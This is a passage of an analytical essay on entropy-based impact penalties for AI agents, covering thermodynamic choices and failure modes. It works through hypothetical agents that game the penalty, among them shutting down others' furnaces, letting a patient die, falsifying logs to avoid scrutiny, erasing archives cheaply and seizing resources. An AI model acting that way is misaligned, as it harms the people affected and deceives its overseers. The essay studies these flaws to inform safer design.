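Dewar later described MEPP as an "inference algorithm" rather than a physical law. On this reading, a scientist uses MEPP to make the best prediction from the known constraints on a system. If the prediction fails, the scientist concludes that a constraint was missing and looks for it. This may be a useful way to work, but no observation could then show that MEPP is false. Han and colleagues warn of circular reasoning. Whatever a system's entropy production turns out to be, someone can call it the highest that the constraints allow.

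Martyushev and Seleznev reject this reading and insist that experiments could refute MEPP. They propose measuring entropy production when a complex system switches from one state to another. If the most probable outcome were the state with the lowest production, their broader principle would be false.

Di Vita (2014), in *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions*, claims to have found stable states with minimum entropy production. He begins with filaments of electric current in a very dense plasma. If the temperature is uniform, a filament is stable only when it gives off the least heat. He then uses a change of variables to extend the result to an equation that describes waves in many materials. The extension depends on dropping several terms from the equations, so it is weaker evidence than a direct calculation for those materials would be.

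### Work from 2025 and 2026

Ray and Boyd found that large, densely connected networks nearly minimise entropy production, and they also looked for the maximum. If one state of a network starts with zero probability and the network can hop into it from another, the formula for entropy production gives an infinite rate at the first instant. A steady state has a finite rate, so it never reaches the maximum. In networks of 729 states, the steady state typically produced only about 5 per cent more entropy than the minimum, while distributions chosen at random produced about twice the minimum. On this evidence, a large, dense network that starts in an arbitrary condition will usually produce less entropy as it settles.

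Supporters of MEPP can object that Ray and Boyd searched for the maximum among all probability distributions, whereas the principle is meant for choosing among steady states. Each of these networks has only one steady state, so there are no others to compare it with. For systems with several stable states, Ray and Boyd cite conflicting results. Some researchers found that the state with the highest entropy production was the most likely, and others found that the state with the lowest was the most stable.

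Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics*, argue for MEPP and apply it to the origin of life. In their model, chains of simple genetic molecules help one another to make copies. Once the concentration of chains passes a critical value, the number of chains and the entropy produced by the reactions both grow exponentially. Sawada and colleagues regard this as an example of MEPP. But the growth follows from the reaction rates they put into the model, so it would happen even if MEPP were false.

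Han and colleagues tested Swenson's claim and MEPP in the laboratory, using a system simple enough to calculate the maximum in advance. They suspended silver flakes or wires in alcohol between two electrodes and connected the sample to a voltage source through a fixed resistor. The electric field pulls the particles into conductive chains. As a chain grows, the sample's resistance falls and the current rises.

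With an 80 V source and a 500 kΩ resistor, the whole circuit can give off heat at a rate of at most V²/R = 12.8 mW. At room temperature, this would produce about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ J/K of entropy per second. The circuit would reach this limit only if the sample had no resistance. In 21 runs with silver flakes at various voltages, the final current averaged 96.6 per cent of the maximum.

A current of 97 per cent of the maximum is less impressive than it sounds, because it means only that the sample has about 3 per cent of the resistor's resistance. A copper wire between the electrodes would come closer to the maximum. The average also includes only runs in which a chain formed. At low voltages, no chain formed and the flakes sank to the bottom.

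Han and colleagues then connected two samples in parallel, so both always had the same voltage. In 14 of 15 runs, only one sample formed a lasting chain. As soon as its resistance dropped, the voltage across both samples fell, and the field in the other became too weak to build a chain. At 300 V the current was enough for both, and they carried 54 and 44 per cent of the maximum. In another run, the first chain broke and the second sample formed one in its place.

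Han and colleagues interpret this as competition for a limited supply of free energy, and propose it as the physical basis of natural selection. They argue that the result supports Swenson, because the current ends up on the path that produces entropy fastest. The experiment clearly shows how one structure can prevent another from forming. However, the two samples were nominally identical, and the one that happened to form a chain first usually succeeded. Nobody measured how much entropy the other sample would have produced if it had been first. Ordinary circuit theory explains the outcome without any principle of maximum production.

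### What MEPP would mean for an entropy penalty

If MEPP were true despite these objections, it would determine which steady state a system reaches under given constraints, and whatever controls the system is one of those constraints. If Han and colleagues had used a 5 MΩ resistor instead of a 500 kΩ one, the maximum heat output at 80 V would have been 1.28 mW instead of 12.8 mW. A good enough chain could still have come close to that lower maximum while the circuit produced a tenth of the entropy.

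An AI system's policy can act as a constraint in the same way. If an agent turns off a heater to avoid an entropy penalty, the room settles into a new steady state with lower entropy production, just as it would if a person had turned it off. No version of MEPP rules this out. Martyushev and Seleznev agree with Landauer that an experienced engineer could combine known components so that their total entropy production behaved in any chosen way. Computers and their power supplies are made of such components.

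A more practical problem is that when one agent uses little free energy, competing agents may use what it leaves. When one of the silver samples carried almost no current, the whole circuit still came within a few per cent of its maximum, because the other sample carried the rest. Similarly, a penalty on one AI system does not limit what other systems do with the electricity it leaves unused, and this would be true even if MEPP were false.

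The silver experiment also shows how a penalty on the heat from the sample alone could favour a change that nearly doubles the heat from the whole circuit. When the sample's resistance equals the resistor's, the sample gives off 3.2 mW and the whole circuit 6.4 mW. If the sample's resistance then falls to 3 per cent of the resistor's, the sample gives off less than 0.4 mW, but the circuit's total rises to 12.4 mW.

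### From a tendency to a moral direction

Han and colleagues extend their argument to the future of civilisation. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy available to a planet, a star or a galaxy. They extrapolate the roughly exponential growth in human energy use over the past two centuries and predict that humanity, if it survives, will reach the first level within 200 to 500 years. They call the ascent "not optional or cultural", but their circuit gives little reason to believe this, since the forecast comes from extending a historical curve. They also speculate that very advanced civilisations would use reversible computers that dissipate almost nothing per bit, so even in their account a civilisation could produce a lot of entropy in total while its computers produce little.

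Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and advocates developing technology as fast as possible, draw a moral conclusion from a similar prediction. They argue that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use ever more free energy, and that people should therefore help build such a civilisation.

The usual reply comes from the philosopher David Hume, who observed around 1740 that a statement about what ought to happen does not follow from statements about what does happen. Iron tends to rust, for example, but people still have reason to protect bridges with paint. A burning forest produces entropy much faster than a living one, but hardly anyone would consider the fire an improvement. Urging people to support the ascent would also be unnecessary if physics made it inevitable.

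An accelerationist can fill the gap with a moral premise, such as that abundant energy allows more people to live well. This is a serious argument, but it rests on the value of people's lives, so it supports using energy only where that improves those lives. Hume's point applies equally to an entropy penalty. Producing little entropy is not good in itself, so anyone who wants to penalise an AI system for producing entropy needs evidence that entropy production is associated with harm.

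## What an entropy penalty has to specify

Looking for that evidence requires a formula for the penalty. In the general form U = u − μR, R is the agent's impact, and "the entropy the agent produces" is too imprecise to give R a value. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the design of any impact penalty into three choices: a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a weight for the penalty relative to the task. Designers who measure deviation by entropy also have to choose a coarse-graining, a boundary and a time horizon.

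### Comparing two times or two futures

Under the second law, an isolated system has, on average, at least as much entropy later as it had earlier. An impact penalty usually compares two possible worlds over the same period instead, one in which the agent carries out a plan and one in which it takes the null action. Total entropy rises in both worlds, and no law of physics determines which rise is larger.

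For example, a 1 kW heater left on in a room at 293 K produces about 3.4 J/K of entropy every second, or 12,300 J/K in an hour. An agent whose computer draws 10 W produces about 100 J/K in the same hour. If the agent starts by switching off the heater, the room's production for the hour falls from 12,300 J/K to 100 J/K. The agent has still raised entropy, as the second law requires, but by 12,200 J/K less than the heater would have.

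A penalty can also compare two times, as the second law does. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to assign each state of an environment a number, h, that tends to increase as time passes. States with more broken vases get a higher h, because vases break far more often than they mend. At each step the agent loses

β max(h(now) − h(before), 0),

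where β sets the weight of the penalty. Reversible changes leave h the same on average and so cost nothing. Nobody has to work out what would have happened without the agent.

The result depends on whose behaviour the network learns from. Rahaman and colleagues point out that if the data came from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, the network might give intact vases a higher number than broken ones. They therefore use data from random actions, which are very unlikely to mend anything but may leave much of a complex environment unexplored.

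This penalty also applies to changes the agent did not cause. If an ice cube melts while the agent is working, h rises and the agent loses reward, so it has a reason to stop the ice from melting. Comparing with the null action avoids this, because the ice melts in both futures.

### Defining the null action

Researchers mostly use either an initial baseline, in which the agent does nothing from the outset, or a stepwise baseline, in which it does nothing from the latest step onwards. After switching off the heater, the agent produces 3.4 J/K less entropy in every later second than under the initial baseline. If each step lasts one second and the penalty covers only that second, the stepwise baseline counts this reduction just once, because from then on doing nothing also leaves the heater off.

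Designers can include later effects in a stepwise penalty by simulating the future after each action, but they must then decide how the agent behaves in the simulation. Lindner and colleagues note that if the simulated agent does nothing after its first action, an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. If the crash set fire to 40 litres of petrol, the baseline would include more than 4 million J/K of entropy. An agent that drove safely could then produce that much entropy in other ways before it exceeded the baseline.

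### Which microscopic differences to count

The laws of motion take each microscopic state of an isolated system to exactly one later state and never merge two states into one. Each state's probability carries over unchanged to the later state, so the fine-grained entropy, S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, stays constant. *Quantum coarse-grained entropy and thermodynamics* (Šafránek, Deutsch and Aguirre, 2017) concludes that this cannot be the entropy that increases under the second law.

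Fine-grained entropy would not work in a penalty either. If the agent and everything it affects form an isolated system, its fine-grained entropy stays the same whether the agent makes tea or burns down the building, so the penalty is zero for every plan.

Entropy can increase once someone groups the microscopic states into classes. Physicists call the result observational entropy:

S = −k Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Vᵢ)

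Here pᵢ is the probability that the system is in class i, and Vᵢ is the number of microscopic states in that class. *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formula adds the uncertainty about which class the system is in to the average uncertainty about its exact state within the class. If the class is certain, the formula reduces to Boltzmann's k ln W.

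The choice of classes can determine whether entropy rises, stays the same or falls. Consider a system with eight microscopic states that moves from state 1 to state 8. If state 1 forms one class and the other seven states form another, entropy rises from zero to k ln 7. If the classes are states 1–4 and states 5–8, entropy stays at k ln 4. If state 8 forms one class and the other seven states form another, entropy falls from k ln 7 to zero.

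The fall is possible because the system started in a known state. *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020) gives a forerunner of the second law. If the starting probabilities are spread evenly within each class, observational entropy cannot later fall below its starting value. This holds for any choice of classes, so designers cannot use it to decide which classes to choose.

Thermodynamics suggests grouping states by how much energy and how many particles each region of space contains. The 2017 paper tested two closely related groupings in a simulation of four quantum particles in a box. When the box doubled in length, both entropies rose quickly and levelled off within about 10 per cent of the standard thermodynamic value. The paper attributes the gap to the system's small size.

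Someone still has to choose the regions. Šafránek and colleagues use the example of an ice cube melting in a cup of water. If the ice is one region and the water is another, the entropy rises as heat flows between them. If each region contains half the ice and half the water, the entropy starts close to its maximum and hardly changes. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses different groupings, including one for a small system in contact with a heat bath and another for energy spreading through space.

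An entropy penalty also has to specify a resolution, because the measured entropy production depends on it. *Entropy production reveals hidden dynamical constraints rather than stochastic disorder* (2026) estimates entropy production from how often a system's path crosses from one cell of a grid to another. Changing the grid from 24 bins to 48 raised the estimate by a factor of 8 to 13, depending on the time step and the size of the area the grid covered. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2025), in *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics*, find that with a less precise instrument, an irreversible process can look reversible and a reversible one can look irreversible. The second law holds at every precision they consider, so it can't be used to choose among them.

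These difficulties are smaller for machines than for molecules. An engineer who measures the heater's power and the room's temperature will get about 3.4 J/K per second regardless of the exact size of the regions. But this grouping counts only differences in energy and matter. Designers could add classes for things people care about, such as whether a vase is whole, but those classes would have almost no weight in a count of microscopic states. If the designers assigned larger weights by hand, they would again be listing what the agent must leave alone.

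The designers also have to keep the classes fixed. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system may benefit from changing how it represents the world, in which case nobody controls how fine its categories are. If the agent used its own categories to calculate the penalty, learning more physics could change the penalty for the same action.

### Where to draw the boundary

Even an agent's own electricity use does not directly give the entropy it produces. Takahashi and Hayashi set out the energy balance for a machine over some period:

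energy consumed = heat given off + change in internal energy + work done outside + energy stored

If a robot draws 3.6 MJ (one kilowatt-hour) and stores 2 MJ of it in a battery, at most 1.6 MJ can have become heat. At 293 K, that much heat carries about 5,500 J/K of entropy, compared with 12,300 J/K if all the energy had become heat. The stored energy will usually become heat later, perhaps in someone else's machine.

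The power supply raises the same problem. A power station that is 40 per cent efficient uses 2.5 J of fuel for each joule of electricity, so including it in the boundary multiplies the agent's entropy production by about 2.5. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), an opinion paper, observes that solar and wind power redirect energy already flowing through the environment, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat. If solar panels reflect as much light as the ground they cover, the same amount of sunlight becomes heat with or without the agent. If the boundary includes that sunlight, the agent adds almost no entropy production relative to the baseline, however much electricity it uses.

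### Earth's entropy budget

Designers might try to avoid these problems by drawing the boundary around the whole planet. Even then, they would have to decide whether to include radiation. Singh and O'Neill compare three ways of defining Earth's climate system:

| What the boundary includes | Entropy production (mW per m² per K) |
|---|---|
| Matter and all radiation | about 1,250 |
| Matter and radiation passing between parts of the system | about 70 to 110 |
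| Matter only | about 35 to 58 |

The total that includes all radiation is so large because sunlight arrives as a narrow beam from a source at nearly 6,000 K, while Earth emits infrared radiation in all directions at an effective temperature of about 255 K. Radiation from an ideal emitter carries entropy of 4F/(3T), where F is the energy flow and T is the emitter's temperature. Earth emits about 238 W per square metre, which carries away entropy at roughly 1,245 mW per square metre per kelvin. Several studies left out the factor of 4/3 and obtained totals 30 to 40 per cent lower.

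The entropy production of matter alone comes from processes such as friction, mixing and the evaporation of water. Singh and O'Neill illustrate its size with a model in which air and water vapour carry about 86 W per square metre from a surface at 288 K to an atmosphere at 255 K. This produces entropy at a rate of 86 × (1/255 − 1/288) ≈ 0.039 W, or 39 mW, per square metre per kelvin.

Earth's surface area is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet produces around 6.4 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin (W/K, or joules per kelvin per second) of entropy counting all radiation, and 1.8 to 3.0 × 10¹³ W/K counting only matter. The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity consumption of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 GW. If all of it becomes heat at 293 K, the data centres produce 1.9 × 10⁸ W/K.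 That is about 3 parts in 10 million of the total with radiation, and 6 to 11 parts in a million of the total for matter alone.

Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Ten more years of growth at that rate would multiply their entropy production by almost five, to about 1.4 parts per million of Earth's total.

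### One agent's share

No measurement of Earth's total entropy production could be precise enough to show what a single agent adds. The highest and lowest estimates for matter alone differ by about 1.2 × 10¹³ W/K, roughly 60,000 times the entropy production of all data centres and more than three trillion times that of a 1 kW heater. Singh and O'Neill also report that estimates of the entropy Earth exports and the entropy its matter produces can differ by up to 30 per cent, although the two should nearly balance over a long period. Finding an agent's share requires measuring close to the agent or using a model to calculate the difference it makes.

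A model has to deal with chaos, because any action slightly disturbs the air, and such disturbances can eventually change the weather. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election. They argue that serving the apricots should not count as high impact, because any number of minor events could have swung the vote. They therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than two particular histories. Lindner and colleagues recommend the same approach, and in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that had used it.

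An entropy penalty has to compare average entropy production over many possible weather patterns. A region of 100,000 square kilometres produces about 5 × 10⁹ W/K at 50 mW per square metre per kelvin. If chance changes in the weather typically alter this total by 0.1 per cent, two simulated futures will differ by about 5 million W/K even if the agent has done nothing important. Reducing the random error to 3.4 W/K, the amount one heater produces, would require averaging about two trillion pairs of independent simulations. A model of one room avoids this problem but leaves out the agent's effects outside the room.

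### How long to keep counting

The penalty needs a time horizon because an action's effect on total entropy can change over time. For example, 250 g of tea produces about 19 J/K of entropy as it cools from 80 °C to a room temperature of 20 °C. If an agent blows on the tea, it cools sooner, so after ten minutes more entropy has been produced than in the baseline. By the next day, the tea has produced 19 J/K in both cases, and the only remaining difference is the small amount of entropy the agent produced by blowing. A short horizon therefore penalises the agent for speeding up cooling that would have happened anyway.

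Heat also keeps producing entropy as it moves to colder places. The heater's kilojoule had produced about 3.7 J/K by the time it leaked outdoors, and the total reaches about 3.9 J/K once Earth has radiated the energy away at an effective 255 K. This increase is small, but the entropy produced as a consequence of human decisions has no such limit. If an agent's advice leads a company to build a factory, a 50-year horizon and a worldwide boundary make the agent responsible for decades of the factory's entropy production.

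### Four versions of the penalty

Once designers have chosen a coarse-graining, a boundary and a horizon, they can write A for the average entropy production expected if the agent carries out its plan, and N for the average if it takes the null action. E is the energy recorded by the agent's own electricity meter, and T is the temperature of its surroundings. The penalty R could then be any of the following:

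- **Total production:** R = A
- **Signed difference:** R = A − N
- **Positive excess:** R = max(A − N, 0)
- **Metered energy:** R = E/T

The table applies them to the room with the forgotten heater over one hour. The computer draws no power if the agent takes the null action, and 10 W otherwise. The second heater runs from a socket that the agent's meter does not cover. Values are in J/K, rounded to the nearest hundred.

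| Plan | Total production | Signed difference | Positive excess | Metered energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 12,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute, leave the heater on | 12,400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch the heater off | 100 | −12,200 | 0 | 100 |
| Switch on a second 1 kW heater | 24,700 | 12,400 | 12,400 | 100 |

Total production and signed difference lead to the same choices if the agent uses an initial baseline, because N is then the same for every plan and subtracting it doesn't change how the plans rank. Both versions reward the agent for reducing entropy production unrelated to its task. With a stepwise baseline, N depends on what the agent has already done, so the two can lead to different choices.

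Total entropy production is the simpler of the two to define because it requires no null action. In a sealed room, engineers can measure it by recording the heat that leaves, the temperature at which it leaves, and any change in the room's contents. As the area grows, the agent's contribution soon becomes too small to distinguish from everything else that produces entropy.

Nobody can measure the signed difference for a single plan, because only one of the two futures happens. For a repeated task, designers could switch the agent on for a randomly chosen half of the days and compare the averages. This might work for an office cleaning robot, but not for a plan that can be carried out only once, such as building a dam.

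Zhu and Zhu propose a signed global balance, which adds the heat from AI to existing human energy use and subtracts the energy AI saves elsewhere. In their example, planning better routes for cargo ships takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and saves tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They give no source for either figure. A tonne of heavy fuel oil holds about 11,000 kWh, so the saving would be roughly 10,000 times the energy used for computing. The saving also depends on the routes ships would otherwise have taken, which a meter on the computer cannot record.

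Positive excess removes the reward for reducing entropy production below the baseline, but an agent can still offset extra production in one place with a reduction in another. If it switches off the heater, it can produce another 12,200 J/K elsewhere before the penalty rises above zero. Designers could prevent some of this by calculating the excess separately for each step, as Rahaman and colleagues do with h. A plan that produces 50 J/K more than the baseline in one step and 50 J/K less in the next would then have a penalty of 50 instead of zero.

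The order of calculation also matters. The formula for positive excess averages over possible futures first and then replaces a negative result with zero. Reversing the order would penalise chance increases in entropy production without subtracting chance decreases. In the weather example, where random differences are typically 5 million W/K, this would add an average penalty of about 2 million W/K to every action, however trivial.

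Metered energy is the easiest version to define and check. A meter records E directly, without requiring the agent to model the rest of the world. Designers still have to decide whether to subtract the machine's idle electricity use and how to divide a server's consumption among several agents. They also have to correct for stored energy and outside work if they want E/T to equal the entropy produced. The greater weakness is that the meter gives the same reading whether the agent switches off one heater or switches on another.

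All four versions also need a weight. Lindner and colleagues note that it generally has to convert units of impact into units of reward. At the earlier weight of 0.1 per J/K, an hour of computing at 10 W incurs a penalty of about 12, while the task is worth at most 1, so the agent would turn down the task even if it affected nothing outside its own processor. An hour's work would be worthwhile only if the weight were below about 0.008 per J/K. A more efficient computer would allow a higher weight, so the right weight depends partly on the hardware.

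An agent has to predict the penalty before it acts, whichever version its designers choose. If they choose metered energy, they can check the prediction against a meter reading afterwards. If they choose signed difference or positive excess, they have to rely on a model of a future that never happened, and for a highly capable agent the best model available may be the agent's own.

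## Whether entropy produced tracks harm done

Even if designers settle all these choices and the agent can predict exactly how much entropy each plan will produce, the penalty protects people only if harmful plans produce more entropy than useful ones. The LessWrong user who replied to the 2022 proposal raised two objections, presenting one as funny and the other as fatal.

### Turning off the stars

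One objection is that a penalty heavy enough to stop an AI system from doing damage would also stop it from doing anything except trying to put out the stars as quickly as possible. The objection applies to total production and signed difference, the two versions of the penalty that reward an agent for lowering entropy production.

The Sun radiates a power F of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W from a surface at a temperature T of about 5,800 K. Its light carries away entropy at a rate of 4F/(3T), or around 9 × 10²² J/K every second, and the Sun has produced nearly all of that entropy. Putting out the Sun one second sooner would offset about 15 million years of entropy production by the world's data centres at their 2025 level.

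No existing AI system could do that, but the same incentive applies to anything that gives off heat. Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task's value, u, but this helps only if the penalty, R, cannot fall below zero. If it can, then at the earlier weight of 0.1 per J/K, switching off the forgotten heater for an hour adds 1,220 to the agent's score, while the task adds at most 1. The agent would therefore score higher by finding furnaces and power stations to shut down than by doing its task.

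Readers of Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a LessWrong post, encountered this problem ten years before the 2022 proposal. One of them suggested making an AI that manufactures paperclips subtract a penalty for the negentropy it uses (roughly, its free energy) from the paperclips' value. If each extra paperclip adds less value and more penalty than the last, the AI should stop at a modest number. For example, if n paperclips are worth √n and the penalty is (n/100)², the best number to make is 184.

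Another reader replied that the penalty's effect depends on whose negentropy it counts. If it covers the whole universe, the AI will eventually find that another paperclip is not worth the penalty, but it will also seize control of everything so that nobody else can use any negentropy. If it covers only the supplies the AI is meant to use, the AI has a reason to steal from elsewhere, or to get others to make paperclips from resources the penalty doesn't cover. The first reader preferred to leave out other people's consumption, so that the AI could treat people as possible allies. Under the wider penalty, it might flood someone's room with nerve gas to stop them using negentropy.

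### Counting only the excess

The usual patch is to penalise only positive excess, so that putting out a star earns the agent nothing.

Someone still has to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which is difficult. If an agent's code and inputs lead it to act, the same code with the same inputs cannot choose to do nothing, so answering the question means imagining that a computation had a different result from the one it has. Nobody has a settled theory of how to do this, so designers have to decide which facts to hold fixed.

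Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the difficulty by sending the start signal through an unstable gas, so that the signal could really fail. But they note that people would probably respond to a failed start by switching the AI on again. The baseline would then contain the same AI doing the same task a few minutes later. Over a long horizon, the two futures would produce nearly equal amounts of entropy, so the penalty would be close to zero even for a destructive plan. They suggest that designers could adapt other methods to make the AI disregard later attempts to start it.

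### Rearranging things without much heat

The fatal objection is that many policies rearrange the world completely while producing little entropy. Counting only the excess does nothing about these.

Boiling a kettle can be compared with destroying an archive. Heating a litre of water from 20 °C to 100 °C takes about 335 kJ of electricity and produces about 1,010 J/K of entropy. As the water cools in a room at 20 °C, it produces another 130 J/K, for a total of about 1,140 J/K.

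Suppose the only copy of a historical archive fills a one-terabyte drive. Overwriting the drive at 200 megabytes a second and 6 W takes 5,000 seconds and produces about 100 J/K of entropy, less than a tenth as much as the kettle. If the drive encrypts its contents, an agent can destroy the archive by erasing the key, which might take the drive one second. A false message that starts a run on a bank might take 10 J to send.

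| Action | Entropy produced (J/K) |
|---|---|
| Boil a litre of water and let it cool | 1,140 |
| Overwrite the archive | 100 |
| Send the false message | 0.03 |
| Erase the archive's encryption key | 0.02 |

The penalty for making tea for four people is therefore more than 50,000 times the penalty for destroying the archive. At a weight of 0.1 per J/K, an agent whose task is worth at most 1 would never boil even a cupful of water, but it could erase nearly 500 keys.

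Including later consequences does not reliably correct this ranking. If the false message bankrupts a factory that uses 1 MW, each day of closure reduces entropy production by about 300 million J/K. A signed penalty would reward the agent for the bankruptcy, and a penalty on positive excess would ignore it. A different lie might make thousands of people drive out of a city, which would produce a lot of entropy. The penalty depends on whether the victims end up using more energy or less.

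Moving objects raises the same problem. Sliding a 100-gram bottle of pills one metre along a shelf turns about 0.3 J into heat and produces 0.001 J/K, whether the agent is tidying the shelf or swapping a patient's medicine for a poison. Suppose robots shuffle a library of a million uncatalogued books, wheeling each 500-gram book 100 metres on carts whose rolling resistance is 1 per cent of the load. Excluding waste from the robots' motors and processors, this produces about 17,000 J/K, the same as boiling 15 kettles. Putting the books back would produce about as much again, so the penalty for repairing the damage would be about the same as the penalty for causing it.

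Highly destructive plans, which the 2022 proposal was meant to prevent, often do involve a great deal of energy, as its defenders can point out. Burning down a house that contains 10 tonnes of dry wood releases about 160 GJ and produces around 550 million J/K of entropy, far more than a tidying robot would. But a household that uses 15,000 kWh a year for heating produces about the same amount in three years. A limit on entropy could prevent both the fire and the heating, but the amount produced can't be used to tell which one people want.

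### Assigning fault

Entropy offsets make rearrangement even easier, because so many processes constantly produce entropy that an agent can usually find some to reduce. Switching off the forgotten heater for an hour would offset the entropy from boiling more than ten kettles, or from erasing about 600,000 keys.

To prevent this, designers might try to separate the entropy that is the agent's fault from the entropy that is not. As a first attempt, they could say that an event is not the agent's fault if it would also have happened under the null action. If A_j and N_j are the average entropy produced by event j with the agent's plan and with the null action, the penalty becomes

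R = Σ_j max(A_j − N_j, 0).

Savings on one event no longer cancel extra production on another, so switching off the heater earns no allowance.

Suppose an agent that controls a river gate sends 1,000 cubic metres of water through a village instead of down its usual channel. If the water falls 10 metres on either route, it produces about 330,000 J/K of entropy whichever way it goes, so positive excess for the whole valley is close to zero. If the flood counts as a separate event, it adds 330,000 J/K to the penalty, because the village would otherwise have stayed dry.

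This is an improvement, but it depends on treating the channel and the village as two events. If the designers' model has a single event called "the river runs downhill", the penalty is zero again. Physics does not divide the world into events, so the designers have to do it, which requires some idea of which differences matter to people. Even with two events, sending the water through an empty field has the same penalty as sending it through the village. The patch also leaves the penalty for erasing the key at 0.02 J/K.

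The person who raised the objections doubted that further patches would help. An agent that looks for the best plan under a flawed penalty is in effect searching for flaws its designers missed, and the better it plans, the more it finds. Armstrong and Levinstein have a similar worry about their own approach. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

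### Offsetting, freezing and chaos

In the talk MIRI published, Yudkowsky named several flaws in his particle-distance penalty. An entropy penalty has some of these flaws in a different form.

One flaw is that the agent may cancel the benefits people wanted. An AI that cures cancer with the least possible change to the world would ensure the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics the same. An entropy penalty could create the same incentive. A patient who lives another 30 years produces about 300 million J/K of entropy through body heat alone, more than half as much as the house fire. If the penalty covers the patient's later life, the agent can avoid all of that entropy by letting the patient die. Designers could exempt the results of a successful cure, but they would then have to decide which results to exempt.

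Yudkowsky also warned that the agent might try to make everything look as though it had done nothing, for instance by deceiving people. An entropy penalty gives the agent no direct incentive to do this, because entropy does not depend on appearances, but it can give an indirect one. If operators notice something unusual, they may hold meetings, run tests and fly in experts, all of which produce entropy. The agent could prevent this by falsifying a log file, which produces almost no entropy.

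Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed measuring an AI's impact by comparing the world with one where the AI did not exist. Yudkowsky pointed out a related failure in the discussion of the proposal. He objected that an AI designed to minimise this difference would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its accidental effects and return the world to its original course. In his example, an AI answers a question with "YES", and the person reading the answer sneezes. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

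Positive excess compares only the amount of entropy with the baseline, so it gives an agent no reason to replace the missing hurricane and lets it produce the same amount of entropy elsewhere without penalty. The winds of a mature hurricane dissipate roughly 1.5 × 10¹² W, so each hour without one would let the agent produce another 1.8 × 10¹³ J/K, about as much as boiling 16 billion kettles. Total production and signed difference would reward the agent for calming storms and, in the extreme, for bringing the whole world to a standstill.

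Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that an AI's probability estimates would usually not change in this way. He gave the example of a hurricane that happens if an odd number of a million yes-or-no events are "yes". Changing one event, such as a sneeze, always reverses the outcome. But if at least one other event is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane stays at 50 per cent. An entropy penalty that compares averages would therefore neither blame nor credit the agent for the sneeze.

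This defence covers only effects that the agent cannot predict. Another participant, wedrifid, imagined asking the AI whether a certain program ever halts. Its answer completes a proof that leads, by steps the AI can foresee, to a new technology for producing energy. The effect does not average out, and refusing to answer might have large effects too. An entropy penalty with a long horizon makes the problem worse, because using more energy produces more entropy, so the agent would have a reason to withhold the proof or discourage people from using it.

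Chaotic systems also give an agent freedom to do harm. Yudkowsky argued that if any action will eventually send every molecule in the atmosphere somewhere else, the particle-distance penalty is already close to its maximum, and the agent may as well put the molecules wherever it likes. It could even turn the carbon dioxide into diamond-like structures. Here a penalty on energy does better. Separating the carbon from the oxygen takes at least 33 MJ for each kilogram of carbon, so metered energy would add more than 110,000 J/K per kilogram to the penalty. (A penalty on entropy production might add much less, because an ideal process would store that energy in the carbon and oxygen instead of turning it into heat.)

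However, an agent that could predict a storm well enough might redirect it with a series of tiny disturbances. The storm would produce about as much entropy over a city as over the open sea, so neither kind of penalty would give the agent much reason to steer it away from the city.

### Effects that disappear into entropy

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of impact nearly reverses the entropy penalty. It counts an effect as low impact if every trace of it disappears into entropy or a chaotic process. In their example, if nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether a particular person existed in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact.

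To apply this to an AI, they imagine an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power examining the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. The penalty is

R = E′(|P(g|X, b) − P(g|¬X, b)|).

Here X means the AI was switched on, ¬X means it was not, b is the background information available beforehand, and g is the state of the world at the later time. P is the ideal reasoner's probability, and E′ is the AI's own estimate of the average. R is zero if the future is equally likely whether or not the AI was on.

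An ideal reasoner who could examine everything might always detect the AI, since the laws of motion never merge two microscopic states into one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest a second version, which measures how much evidence the reasoner needs. The reasoner receives a growing random sample of the data until one hypothesis is, on average, ten times as well supported as the other. This takes about 2,300 pieces of data if each favours "on" by a factor of 1.001, and about 230 million if the factor is 1.00000001. The more data the reasoner needs, the smaller the impact, so the penalty has to fall as the amount of data needed rises.

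A week after someone boils a kettle, the heat has leaked outdoors and hardly any evidence of the boiling remains. Its impact on the undetectability measure is then almost zero, but the entropy penalty still includes the 1,140 J/K it produced. Burning a kilogram of paper records produces about 55,000 J/K, yet if the records were the main evidence of what the AI had done, burning them would reduce its detectable impact. An AI penalised for detectable impact might therefore burn the records, whereas an entropy penalty should discourage it from doing so.

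The reversal is only partial, because burning down a house produces a lot of entropy and also leaves obvious traces. Combining the two penalties would discourage both fires and cover-ups, but some losses would escape both penalties. If everyone has forgotten about the archive, erasing its key produces almost no entropy and leaves almost no sign that anything is missing. That counts as harm only if someone would later have found the archive and valued it.

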